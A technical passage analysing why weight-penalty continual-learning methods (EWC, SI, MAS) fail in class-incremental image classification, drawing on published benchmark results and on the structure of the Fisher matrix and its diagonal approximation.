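On the ImageNet subset, the penalty has much less effect on both forgetting and new learning. EWC forgets 3.7 points less than fine-tuning and scores 1.5 points lower on new tasks. The same calculation gives a gain of 1.8 points, which again matches the final accuracies. The network behaves almost as if it had no penalty, either because the penalty is too weak or because it protects the wrong weights.

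### Newer results for EWC, SI and MAS

Xuan Liu and Xiaobin Chang published a broader comparison in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on three datasets, both with classes split equally across tasks and with a large first task, and averaged the results over three runs. Besides EWC, SI and MAS, they tested online EWC, which keeps a single running total of importances and gradually discounts older ones.

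The table gives final accuracy in per cent. In the columns for a large first task, the number of steps excludes the first task. The top row gives the last-task share, the fraction of all classes that belong to the last task. For 20 steps after a large first task, this share is 3% on the two 100-class datasets and 2.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

| Dataset and method | Equal, 5 tasks | Equal, 10 tasks | Equal, 20 tasks | Large first, 5 steps | Large first, 10 steps | Large first, 20 steps |
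|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last-task share** | **20** | **10** | **5** | **10** | **5** | **3 or 2.5** |
| CIFAR-100: EWC | 17.8 | 10.6 | 5.5 | 14.6 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100: SI | 13.1 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100: online EWC | 26.1 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| CIFAR-100: MAS | 29.5 | 23.4 | 13.2 | 35.4 | 29.1 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet subset: EWC | 20.8 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
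| ImageNet subset: SI | 17.8 | 9.1 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet subset: online EWC | 26.6 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet subset: MAS | 45.3 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 21.1 | 13.7 | 7.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: EWC | 20.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: SI | 12.1 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: online EWC | 24.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: MAS | 20.0 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 25.5 | 15.3 | 11.7 |

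On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, EWC scores 12.4% and 13.1% in the older studies and 10.6% in Liu and Chang. SI scores 13.6% in the older work and 9.9% in Liu and Chang. These differences are small enough that the choice of network and settings could explain them.

MAS scores 13.9% in the study by Masana and colleagues and 23.4% here, on the same classes with the same number of tasks. On five equal tasks from the ImageNet subset it reaches 45.3%, more than twice the score of EWC. A penalty with one importance value per weight can therefore do much better than fine-tuning in some class-incremental tests. Online EWC also beats ordinary EWC in every column, sometimes by a factor of two or three, and so does the paper's corrected version of EWC. All of these methods ignore interactions between parameters, so that cannot be the only reason EWC and SI score so low.

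Other methods that store no old images do better still. The supplement to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* compares EWC with three more recent ones, FeTrIL, PASS and SSRE. On ten equal tasks from CIFAR-100, their average accuracies are 52.1%, 52.2% and 44.4%, against 27.3% for EWC. The lack of old images makes the problem harder, but a method can still beat fine-tuning without them.

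Distillation's lead over EWC in the older studies makes it look more reliable than it is. The supplement also includes a multi-class version of LwF on CIFAR-100 with a large first task. With five later steps, it averages 45.9% accuracy, well above EWC's 32.8%. With ten steps the two are nearly level, at 27.4% and 27.0%, and with twenty they are at 20.1% and 19.6%.

### The share of the last task

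EWC's scores in the equal splits are close to the last-task share on all three datasets. To see what this implies about old tasks, let $s$ be the last-task share, $a_{\text{last}}$ the accuracy on the last task and $a_{\text{old}}$ the accuracy on all earlier classes. In each case the network chooses among every class so far. The final accuracy is then

$$A = s\,a_{\text{last}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{old}}$$

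A network that forgets every earlier class has $a_{\text{old}} = 0$, so its final accuracy is at most $s$. Anything above $s$ must come from old classes. Since $a_{\text{last}}$ lies between 0 and 1, the formula also limits what the old classes can contribute:

$$\frac{A-s}{1-s} \;\le\; a_{\text{old}} \;\le\; \frac{A}{1-s}$$

With ten equal tasks, $s$ is 0.1, so EWC's 13.1% in the study by Masana and colleagues means its accuracy on the 90 old classes is between 3% and 15%. LwF's is between 22% and 34%. MAS scores 45.3% on five tasks from the ImageNet subset, so it must classify at least 32% of the old classes' images correctly.

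A network whose final accuracy equals the last task's share of the classes may still have retained something from earlier tasks. EWC scores 20.2% on Tiny-ImageNet split into five equal tasks of 40 classes. If it classified 70% of the last task's images correctly, that task would contribute 14 points, and accuracy on the old classes would have to be about 8% to make up the rest. EWC probably retains a little, but its score is barely above the 20% that a network would get by classifying every image from the last task correctly and none from the others.

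Average accuracy follows the same pattern. A network that gets only the latest task right would average 46% over five equal tasks, 29% over ten and 18% over twenty. For the same numbers of tasks, EWC averages 39.0%, 27.9% and 18.1% on CIFAR-100, and 42.4%, 28.8% and 18.7% on the ImageNet subset.

A confusion matrix shows whether a network remembers its first task or its last, which these scores cannot, because it counts how often the network assigns images of each class to every other class. Zhou and colleagues drew such matrices for five equal tasks from CIFAR-100 and found that networks trained with either fine-tuning or EWC had lost most of what they had learned about earlier classes. They also measured a large amount of forgetting, which is consistent with this.

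### More classes or more tasks?

Liu and Chang's table gives a first indication of whether classes or tasks matter more. With 5, 10 and 20 equal tasks, EWC scores 17.8%, 10.6% and 5.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 20.2%, 11.4% and 5.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The score roughly halves each time the number of tasks doubles, but twice as many classes make little difference.

These datasets also differ in their images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of classes. Zhou and colleagues recorded accuracy after every task, which allows a comparison within one dataset. With five classes per task, the network has seen 25 classes after five tasks and 50 after ten; with ten classes per task, it has seen 50 and 100. The table compares these accuracies, in per cent.

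| Tasks so far | Classes so far | Last-task share | EWC, CIFAR-100 | EWC, ImageNet subset | LwF, CIFAR-100 | LwF, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 40.8 | 56.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 24.2 | 19.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 19.9 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 24.8 | 36.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 12.4 | 11.1 | 23.3 | 33.1 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 12.6 | 17.7 |

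After five tasks, EWC scores between 19% and 24% whether it has seen 25, 50 or 100 classes. After ten tasks, it scores between 10% and 14% with either 50 or 100 classes. With 50 classes, its accuracy falls from 24.2% to 13.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 19.9% to 10.7% on the ImageNet subset when the number of tasks rises from five to ten. These figures all come from one shuffled class order, so differences of three or four points may be chance, but the drop from five to ten tasks is too large and consistent to be.

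EWC also falls behind long before the label set becomes large. In the ten-task experiment by Masana and colleagues, the network has only 20 classes to choose from after the second task, but EWC and SI have already forgotten most of the first. EWC scores 39.8% and SI 41.2%, compared with 38.2% for fine-tuning and 55.4% for LwF.

When classes are split equally, the last task's share of them is one divided by the number of tasks, so these results could reflect either quantity. A large first task separates the two. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on 50 classes first and then on five tasks of ten, which gives six tasks instead of ten but still leaves a tenth of the classes in the last one. EWC ends at 11.5% on both datasets, compared with 12.4% and 11.1% after ten equal tasks. Fine-tuning ends at 9.1% on CIFAR-100 in both layouts.

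Another experiment used 50 classes followed by two tasks of 25, so the last of the three tasks held 25% of the classes. EWC scores 23.9% on each dataset. With three equal tasks, the last would hold 33%, so the last task's share predicts the score better than the number of tasks does. For EWC in these experiments, the total number of classes matters little, and the number of tasks matters mainly because it determines how small the last task is.

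More classes do hurt some methods. With five tasks, LwF drops from 40.8% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100 as the total rises from 25 to 100 classes. MAS scores 20.0% on five tasks from Tiny-ImageNet, less than half its score on the ImageNet subset. These methods retain enough about old classes to lose accuracy when those classes are harder to tell apart, whereas EWC retains so little that a larger label set can reduce its accuracy only a little further.

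### When the first task holds half the classes

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, networks start with 76.5% accuracy on the first 50 classes of CIFAR-100. After one more task of ten classes, accuracy drops to 20.5% with EWC, 15.2% with fine-tuning and 48.5% with LwF. EWC does poorly even though a large first task should suit a method that protects old weights, since preserving what the network has learned would secure a good score. A network that classified only the newest ten of the 60 classes correctly would score 16.7%, and EWC is already close to that.

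Accuracy falls even more steeply on the ImageNet subset, from 84.4% to 16.0%, with fine-tuning at 15.6%. At this stage the penalty uses only one set of importances, calculated on a network that classified its first task well. The failure therefore cannot depend on errors building up over many tasks.

A network that stopped training after the first task would score far higher than EWC, and higher than LwF too. It would assign every image to one of the first 50 classes, so once all 100 classes had arrived, it would still be right on 76.5% of the CIFAR-100 images from those 50 classes and wrong on all the others. Its final accuracy would be 38.3% on CIFAR-100 and, by the same calculation, 42.2% on the ImageNet subset. EWC gets 11.5% on both after learning the other 50 classes in five steps, and LwF gets 25.1% and 31.4%.

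In the newer results by Liu and Chang, EWC and SI again score lower as the last task shrinks, but their scores follow its share of the classes less closely than in the equal splits. On the ImageNet subset, EWC scores 11.4%, 5.8% and 3.7% with 5, 10 and 20 steps, where the shares are 10%, 5% and 3%. SI stays slightly below the share throughout. On CIFAR-100 with ten steps, EWC scores 11.5%, more than twice the share of 5%, so by the formula above it must classify at least 7% of the older classes' images correctly.

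In this layout, online EWC and MAS reach 29.7% and 35.4% on CIFAR-100 with five steps, well above the last-task share. Both are still below the 38.3% calculated for the network that stopped training after the first task, even though that figure comes from a smaller network. On the ImageNet subset, the best of the four older penalties reaches 23.6%, compared with 42.2% for stopping. A score above the last-task share proves that the network has kept some old knowledge, but when the first task is large, it takes a much higher score to prove that the network has gained anything from the later classes.

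### The evidence at 1,000 classes

If the same pattern holds on the full ImageNet, the last task's share of the classes predicts the highest possible score. A network that remembers only its last task would score at most 10% after ten equal tasks of 100 classes, and at most 5% if it learned 500 classes first and then ten tasks of 50. Either score would be far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, but the network could reach it without recognising a single old class.

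The published results allow only a loose check of these predictions. Zhou and colleagues tested on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet but give the results as curves, without the final accuracies that they tabulate for the smaller datasets. They report that most methods follow the same trend as on CIFAR-100. This trend is consistent with EWC staying near fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish how close the accuracy of either is to the last-task share.

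Masana and colleagues used two datasets of 1,000 classes, ImageNet and VGGFace2, a set of face photographs in which each person is a class. They split each dataset into 25 tasks of 40 classes, so the last task holds 4% of the classes. All the weight penalties they report on these datasets use exemplars, so the scores don't test whether EWC can work without old images. They report EWC on both datasets and Riemannian walk, a hybrid of EWC and SI, on ImageNet. After the CIFAR-100 comparison, they continued mainly with EWC and two distillation methods, and they don't report SI on its own at this scale.

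Liu and Chang test no more than the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, so none of the three studies gives a result for SI on 1,000 classes. The evidence that EWC fails on 1,000 classes comes mostly from the trend on smaller datasets and much less from exact scores.

### Task size, training from scratch and penalty strength

When classes are split equally among tasks, the total number of classes $C$, the number of tasks $B$ and the number of classes per task $m$ are related by $C = B \times m$, so changing one means changing at least one other. Doubling the classes while keeping ten tasks, for example, doubles the size of every task. Larger tasks contain more images and more kinds of object, so the network can learn better features from each, which may compensate for having more classes to tell apart.

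EWC scores nearly the same on 50 and 100 classes after ten tasks, but this does not prove that adding classes has no effect, since a harder choice and better features could cancel out. Keeping the task size fixed would not isolate the effect of classes either, because more classes would then mean more tasks and a smaller share of the classes in the last task. The results do rule out a simple account in which EWC does well on small label sets and fails once there are too many classes, because it already fails with 20.

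In all these experiments with EWC and SI, the network starts with random weights, which still have to change a lot after a small first task. EWC's derivation assumes that the weights stay near their old values, so training from scratch puts it at a disadvantage. A large first task provides better features, but EWC still fell from 76.5% to 20.5%. A network pretrained on a much larger collection of images might behave differently.

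The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because each study handled it differently. Masana and colleagues used a procedure designed to work without access to past or future tasks. For each new task, they first measured the accuracy that fine-tuning could reach. They then trained with a strong penalty, halving $\lambda$ and trying again until the network reached at least 80% of that accuracy. The starting values were 10,000 for EWC, 1 for SI and 400 for MAS, which are not comparable because the methods produce importances of different sizes.

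This procedure is realistic, but it selects the first penalty that lets the network learn the new task, rather than the one that gives the best final accuracy. It does not check how well the network separates new classes from old ones, and if the starting value passes, it never tests a stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues instead tried $\lambda$ values of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for EWC, and found that 1,000 worked best. The best value was inside the range, which is evidence against EWC just needing a much stronger or weaker penalty. But a single value may not suit every dataset. On the ImageNet subset, where EWC learned and forgot almost as much as fine-tuning did, a stronger penalty might have made more difference.

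The supplement by Liu and Chang tests the effect of $\lambda$ only for their corrected version of EWC. That version's average accuracy on ten equal tasks from CIFAR-100 peaks at $\lambda$ values of about 10,000 to 20,000. These values don't apply to the original method because its importances are much smaller. For SI, none of the three studies reports a search for the penalty strength that gives the best final accuracy, so tuning may explain more of SI's low scores than of EWC's.

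## What does one importance number per weight leave out?

The usual explanation for these low scores is that the penalty ignores parameter interaction, the effect on the loss of changing two weights together. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) objects that EWC's diagonal approximation ignores correlations. Yin, Sun and Wu (2025) make the same criticism of EWC, SI and MAS in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*. The omission follows directly from the penalty's formula, but it is harder to establish how much damage it does and whether the damage grows with the number of classes.

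### Two weights that act together

Suppose training on the old task ended at a minimum of its loss, and the curvature there for two of the weights is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The 1s are the curvature for each weight alone, and the 0.9 is the interaction. Moving the weights by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ raises the old loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_1^2+1.8\,\Delta_1\Delta_2+\Delta_2^2\right)$$

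If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the old loss rises by only 0.1, because the two changes nearly cancel. If both weights rise by 1, the loss rises by 1.9. A diagonal penalty has no middle term, so with $\lambda = 1$ it equals 1 in both cases. That is ten times the actual increase in the first case and about half of it in the second.

Better importance values would not help, because the penalty squares each weight's change and so removes its sign. Any method with one number per weight, including SI and MAS, must therefore give (1, −1) and (1, 1) the same penalty. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't help either. Setting it to 1.9 gives the harmful move the correct penalty but makes the penalty for the nearly harmless move 19 times too large.

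Both errors affect what the network learns next. Suppose the new task's loss falls by 0.1 for each unit that the first weight rises or the second falls. With a penalty based on the full matrix, the weights settle at (1, −1), which lowers the new loss by 0.2 and raises the old one by 0.1. With the diagonal penalty, they stop at (0.1, −0.1), and the new loss falls by only 0.02. If the new loss instead falls by 1 for each unit that either weight rises, the full penalty stops both weights at 0.53, where the old loss has risen by 0.53. The diagonal penalty lets both weights reach 1, which raises the old loss by 1.9.

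The Fisher matrix shows where the difference comes from. For one image and one label, let $g_i$ be the slope of the log-probability with respect to weight $i$. A small move changes the log-probability by about $\sum_i g_i\Delta_i$. The two versions of the Fisher combine these contributions differently:

$$\Delta^{\top}F\Delta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i g_i\Delta_i\Big)^2\Big],\qquad \Delta^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(F)\,\Delta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i g_i^2\Delta_i^2\Big]$$

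The full matrix adds all the weights' effects and then squares the total, so opposite effects cancel and similar ones reinforce. The diagonal squares each effect before adding, so effects can't cancel or reinforce. The full-matrix result can be anything from zero to $n$ times the diagonal result, where $n$ is the number of weights that move.

Because of the factor $n$, weak interactions can matter a great deal in a large network. If 1,000 weights each have a curvature of 1, every pair has an interaction of 0.01, and all the weights move by the same amount, the old loss rises by about 11 times the diagonal penalty. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on forgetting in task-incremental learning. For EWC, this bound also grows with the number of weights, which they attribute to the interactions that EWC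 leaves out. The number of classes does not appear in the bound, although each new class adds a row of output weights.

### An upright safe region and a tilted one

We can plot the two weights on a map, with the first increasing to the east and the second to the north. The old solution is at the centre, surrounded by a safe region where the old loss has risen by no more than, say, 0.5.

With the curvature matrix above, the true safe region is a narrow ellipse that runs from north-west to south-east. It reaches 3.2 units from the centre in those directions but only 0.73 units to the north-east and south-west. The diagonal penalty implies a circle of radius 1, which leaves out most of the ellipse and includes points to the north-east and south-west where the old loss is too high.

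If the two importances differed, the circle would become an ellipse stretched north-south or east-west. It could never tilt, because a tilt would mean that the safe range for one weight depends on the other's value, which one importance number per weight can't represent. SI's more even importances make the ellipse rounder but can't tilt it.

The true region here has 2.3 times the area of the circle. If the diagonal entries are correct, the true region is never smaller than the one a diagonal penalty allows. The gap compounds as weights are added, so with ten separate pairs like this one, the true region has about 4,000 times the volume. A diagonal penalty can therefore rule out most of the weight settings that would preserve the old task, while still permitting some that damage it.

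On CIFAR-100, EWC forgot most of the old tasks and also learned new ones less well than fine-tuning did. A penalty that blocks harmless weight changes and penalizes harmful ones too little would cause both problems. But so would badly estimated importances, so these results don't identify the cause.

Whether weights interact also depends on the coordinates used to describe them. In the example, one could replace the two weights with their sum and difference. The curvature matrix would then have no off-diagonal entries, and one importance number per coordinate would be enough. *Rotate your Networks* (Liu, Masana et al., 2018) uses a rotation of this kind to bring the Fisher matrix closer to diagonal before applying EWC.

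### The Fisher matrix of the output layer

The output layer is the place to look for an effect of the number of classes, because it has one row of weights for each class. Its Fisher matrix also has a simple exact form. Take one image, write $h$ for its features and $p$ for the vector of class probabilities, and suppose the label is $y$. The slope of $\log p_y$ with respect to the weights of class $k$ is $(1-p_k)h$ if $k$ is the label and $-p_k h$ otherwise. Averaging the products of these slopes over the labels that the network predicts gives

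$$F_x=\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)\otimes hh^{\top}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. The first matrix, the class factor, has $p_k(1-p_k)$ on its diagonal and $-p_kp_l$ for each pair of different classes. The second, the feature factor, contains the product of every pair of features.

For the Siamese cat, with features (2, 1) and probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the class factor has 0.197 on its diagonal and −0.197 off it. Multiplying these by the square of the first feature gives the 0.79 and −0.79 of the earlier example. We can measure how much the diagonal keeps by its share of the squared norm, which is the sum of the squares of all entries. The diagonal's share is 50% for the class factor and 68% for the feature factor. These shares multiply, so the diagonal holds 34% of the squared norm of the full matrix.

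In this layer, the Fisher matrix is also exactly the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same blocks directly from the loss in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, and these blocks don't depend on the true labels. So the conditions that make the Fisher matrix an unreliable approximation of curvature elsewhere in the network don't matter here.

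### What more classes do to the class factor

The calculations in this part and the next are illustrations, not measurements. If a network's prediction is uniform, giving each of $C$ classes probability $1/C$, the diagonal entries of the class factor are $(C-1)/C^2$ and the cross-class entries are $-1/C^2$. Each cross-class entry is only $1/(C-1)$ times the size of a diagonal one, so its square is $1/(C-1)^2$ times as large. Although there are $C-1$ times as many cross-class entries, together they account for just $1/C$ of the squared norm.

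By this measure, interactions between classes weaken as classes are added, but every row of the class factor still sums to zero. Sweeney (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Updates*, a paper on choosing training data for language models, that this is because the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label always sum to zero. Predictions depend only on the differences between logits, so raising all the logits equally leaves the loss unchanged, however many classes there are.

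This is easy to calculate for the constants that many networks add to their logits, because their Fisher matrix is just the class factor. The table gives the diagonal penalty, with $\lambda = 1$, for raising one of these constants by 1 and for raising all of them by 1. The penalty for raising one constant matches the quadratic estimate of the true increase in loss, but raising all of them doesn't increase the loss at all.

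| Classes | Cross-class entry relative to a diagonal entry | Cross-class share of squared norm | Penalty for raising one logit | Penalty for raising all logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1% | 0.0050 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.1% | 0.00050 | 0.4995 |

With 1,000 classes, each cross-class entry is a thousandth of the size of a diagonal one, but a row contains 999 of them, all negative, and together they cancel the diagonal entry completely. Dropping them can therefore cause a large error in some directions, even though they make up a small share of the squared norm. Without them, the penalty for shifting all the logits by the same amount, which is harmless, is 1,000 times the penalty for changing a single logit by that amount, which does have an effect.

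In this example, however, the penalty is seriously wrong only for the shift. For any change to the constants that adds up to zero, the true increase in loss is $C/(C-1)$ times the penalty, or 1% more with 100 classes. The shift is also harmless only for the classes that were in the softmax when the Fisher was computed. Once new classes are added, lowering all the old logits together favours the new classes, so penalising that change may be useful.

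### A trained network that confuses two classes

A trained network seldom spreads its probability evenly and more often divides nearly all of it among two or three similar classes. If it gives two classes 0.5 each, their diagonal entries are 0.25 each and their two cross-class entries are −0.25 each. The cross-class entries then account for half of the squared norm, regardless of how many classes the network has.

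A less extreme case gives a similar result. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives one class a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 98. Cross-class entries then account for 39% of the squared norm of the class factor, compared with 1% when all the probabilities are equal.

EWC averages the Fisher over many images, and the network confuses different classes on different images. If each class is confused equally often with $m$ others, and the features are the same throughout, each row of the averaged class factor has one diagonal entry and $m$ negative entries, each $1/m$ as large. The cross-class share is then $1/(m+1)$. If a network confused each CIFAR-100 class only with the other four in its related group, the share would be 20%, and adding more groups would not change it. Under these assumptions, the share depends more on how many similar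 classes each class has than on the total number of classes.

There is also a limit to how far the class factor can make the penalty too small. Its quadratic form can be written as a sum over pairs of classes:

$$v^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)v=\sum_{k<l}p_kp_l\,(v_k-v_l)^2\;\le\;2\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,v_k^2$$

where $v_k$ is the change in the logit of class $k$. The inequality holds because $(v_k-v_l)^2$ is never more than $2v_k^2+2v_l^2$. Whatever the probabilities and however many classes there are, ignoring the interactions between logits makes the penalty too small by a factor of two at most. The worst case is a change that raises one of two confused classes and lowers the other by the same amount.

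### Correlated features do not depend on the number of classes

The feature factor $hh^{\top}$ contains no probabilities, so it does not depend directly on the number of classes, although a network trained on more classes may learn different features. It captures interactions between weights in the same row. These weights are multiplied by the features and summed to give a single logit, so a rise in one weight can offset a fall in another and leave the logit unchanged.

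These interactions are much larger than those between classes. If an image has $d$ features of equal size, the diagonal holds only $1/d$ of the squared norm of the feature factor. That is 1.6% for the ResNet-32 used for CIFAR-100, which has 64 features, and 0.2% for a ResNet-18, which has 512.

The off-diagonal entries remain after averaging over images. Features in a standard ResNet are averages of non-negative numbers, so their products are never negative and cannot cancel. Even if 64 features varied independently, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the off-diagonal entries of the averaged matrix would be half as large as the diagonal ones and hold 94% of the squared norm.

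The number of classes has little effect once the two factors are combined. With equal probabilities and 64 equal features, the diagonal holds 1.4% of the squared norm of the output layer's Fisher matrix with 10 classes, 1.5% with 100 and 1.6% with 1,000. In a layer with $d$ features, interactions among features can make the full-matrix penalty up to $d$ times the diagonal penalty, and interactions among classes can double it. The diagonal can therefore underestimate the penalty by a factor of at most $2d$, or 128 with 64 features, whether there are 10 classes or 1,000.

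These two-factor calculations are only approximate for a whole dataset, because images with unusual features may also be the ones the network gets wrong. Sweeney measured the relative error from replacing the averaged matrix with the product of an averaged feature factor and an averaged error factor. Across six feedforward networks, it was between 0.24 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.34. This error is large enough to shift the percentages above, but the limit of $2d$ still holds because it applies to each image separately.

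### Measurements beyond the output layer

Dong and colleagues studied how the number of classes affects the curvature matrix of a whole small network. They divided the matrix into blocks, one for each pair of neurons or pair of classes. For linear models and networks with one hidden layer, with random weights and random inputs, they proved that the off-diagonal blocks shrink relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows. Blocks between different classes in the output layer shrink roughly as $1/C$, which matches the calculation above. Blocks between different neurons in the hidden layer shrink more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{C}$.

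The hidden-layer result comes from cancellation. The interaction between two hidden neurons depends on the products of their output weights, summed over all classes. When those weights are random, the products are negative as often as positive, so their sum grows more slowly with the number of classes than the sum of a single neuron's squared output weights.

Simulations agreed with the theory. At random initialisation, block structure was clear in a network with 500 classes but not in one with two, regardless of how many clusters the data contained. In networks with 500 classes, the structure lasted until the end of training. These results count against the idea that more classes mean stronger interactions.

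The evidence is limited, though, because the trained networks had only eight hidden neurons and their training data were random vectors with labels unrelated to the inputs. Such data contain no similar classes, so they can't produce the kind of confusion that makes cross-class entries large. Dong and colleagues show trained networks only with 500 classes, so it is unclear how the number of classes affects the matrix after training. They also treat a large number of classes as sufficient to cause the block pattern, but not as the only possible cause, because Ronan Collobert reported the pattern in 2004 for a network with two classes.

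The theory also keeps the number of hidden neurons fixed while the number of classes grows. In a layer of 512 neurons, each diagonal block has 511 off-diagonal blocks in the same row. With 100 classes, these could together outweigh the diagonal block even if each were small.

The most important point for EWC is that a nearly block-diagonal matrix can still be far from diagonal. In the output layer, the remaining blocks contain all the interactions between features within a class. EWC discards these too, and the theory does not imply that they shrink.

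The diagonal also leaves out interactions between layers. Sweeney compared the parts of the empirical Fisher that link different layers with those within a single layer. In wide networks with one or two layers, the ratio of their norms was about 0.2 to 0.5, so the links between layers made up between 4% and 20% of the squared norm. In networks with three or more layers, the ratio was above 1, so they made up more than half. The networks in the class-incremental benchmarks have 18 or 32 layers, so if the trend continues, much of what the diagonal leaves out connects different layers. Depth explains this pattern without reference to the number of classes.

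Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured the error from keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. They trained a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, on handwritten digits. The model was small enough to compute its full Fisher matrix, which they did at nine noise levels with 1,024 samples each. The relative error of the diagonal was close to 1 at every level. The square of this error is the share of the matrix's squared norm that lies off the diagonal, so the diagonal held almost none of the squared norm.

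The curvature in the steepest direction was typically ten to a hundred times that in the next steepest, which chance would not produce, although some off-diagonal entries could arise by chance with so few samples. The gradients for different samples pointed in nearly the same direction, so the weights acted almost as a single unit. This may be peculiar to diffusion models. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the task of removing heavy noise, where the best output is close to a rescaled copy of the input, and classifiers have no comparable task. However, at least one study found something similar in classifiers, with de Haan and colleagues reporting an overlap of only 0.09 between the diagonal and the full Fisher.

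A diagonal can be useful even if it accounts for almost none of the matrix's squared norm. In a large network, off-diagonal entries so outnumber diagonal ones that they can make up most of the squared norm even when the interactions are very weak. In Benzing's tests on permuted MNIST, weighting the penalty with the diagonal Fisher clearly beat penalizing every weight equally. The squared norm measures how much of the matrix is missing, but the effect on accuracy depends on whether training on the new task moves the weights in directions where the missing entries matter.

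### Do interactions grow with the number of classes?

One importance number per weight leaves out the interactions between weights, and there are more of these when there are more classes. With 64 features, an output layer for 10 classes has 640 weights, so its Fisher matrix has about 410,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of weights. For 100 classes, the layer has 6,400 weights and the matrix has about 41 million entries. The diagonal keeps one entry in 640 of the smaller matrix and one in 6,400 of the larger.

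The claim that the interactions become stronger relative to the diagonal has much less support. For untrained networks, the proofs by Dong and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. For trained networks, the answer probably depends on whether the added classes resemble the existing ones. None of the measurements above compares trained classifiers with different numbers of classes, so it is an assumption that the effect grows with the number of classes after training.

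Yin and colleagues prove that the rank of the Fisher matrix, the number of independent directions in which a change of weights affects the predictions, never falls as a network sees more data. They take this to mean that the network captures more information for telling classes apart. This is close to an argument that interactions between weights grow as well, but rank doesn't measure interactions. A matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere has the highest possible rank and no interactions, while a large matrix filled with 1s has a rank of one and nearly all of its squared norm off the diagonal.

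EWC computes its first importances after the first task, which has only ten classes in a ten-task split of CIFAR-100. If ignoring interactions between weights became harmful only with large label sets, these early importances should protect the first task fairly well. However, EWC had already forgotten most of that task when the network had seen just 20 classes. Ignoring interactions may still explain part of the failure, but it would have to be harmful from the start.

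## Are the importances themselves measured correctly?

Poorly measured importances could also explain why EWC forgets its first task so quickly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain how they computed the diagonal Fisher and released no official code. Other researchers therefore computed it in different ways, and van de Ven compared the results.

### Four ways to compute the diagonal Fisher

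Write $s_i(x,y)$ for the slope of the log-probability of label $y$ with respect to weight $i$, given image $x$. Every version averages squared slopes over old images. For $N$ images in $M$ minibatches of size $b$, the four versions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,s_i(x,y)^2\\
\text{sampled label:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_x s_i(x,\hat y_x)^2,\quad \hat y_x\sim p(y\mid x)\\
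\text{empirical:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_x s_i(x,y_x)^2\\
\text{squared minibatch:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{B}\Big(\tfrac{1}{b}\sum_{x\in B}s_i(x,y_x)\Big)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The exact version is the diagonal that EWC's derivation requires. The sampled version replaces the sum over labels with one random draw per image, which is correct on average but adds noise. The empirical Fisher uses the true label $y_x$ instead. The squared minibatch version also uses true labels, but averages the slopes over a whole minibatch before squaring.

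This last version comes from how PyTorch, the framework most researchers use, computes gradients. It normally returns only the combined gradient of a minibatch, so squaring each image's gradient separately means processing images one at a time. Two popular continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, square the combined gradient instead. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version in published work.

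*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) calls the practice a mistake. Li and colleagues explain the problem more precisely. Squaring the sum of the images' slopes gives each image's squared slope plus a product for every pair of images. If the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions, these products average to zero, and the result needs only rescaling to be an unbiased estimate of the Fisher. With true labels, the products may not average to zero, so the problem comes from combining minibatches with true labels.

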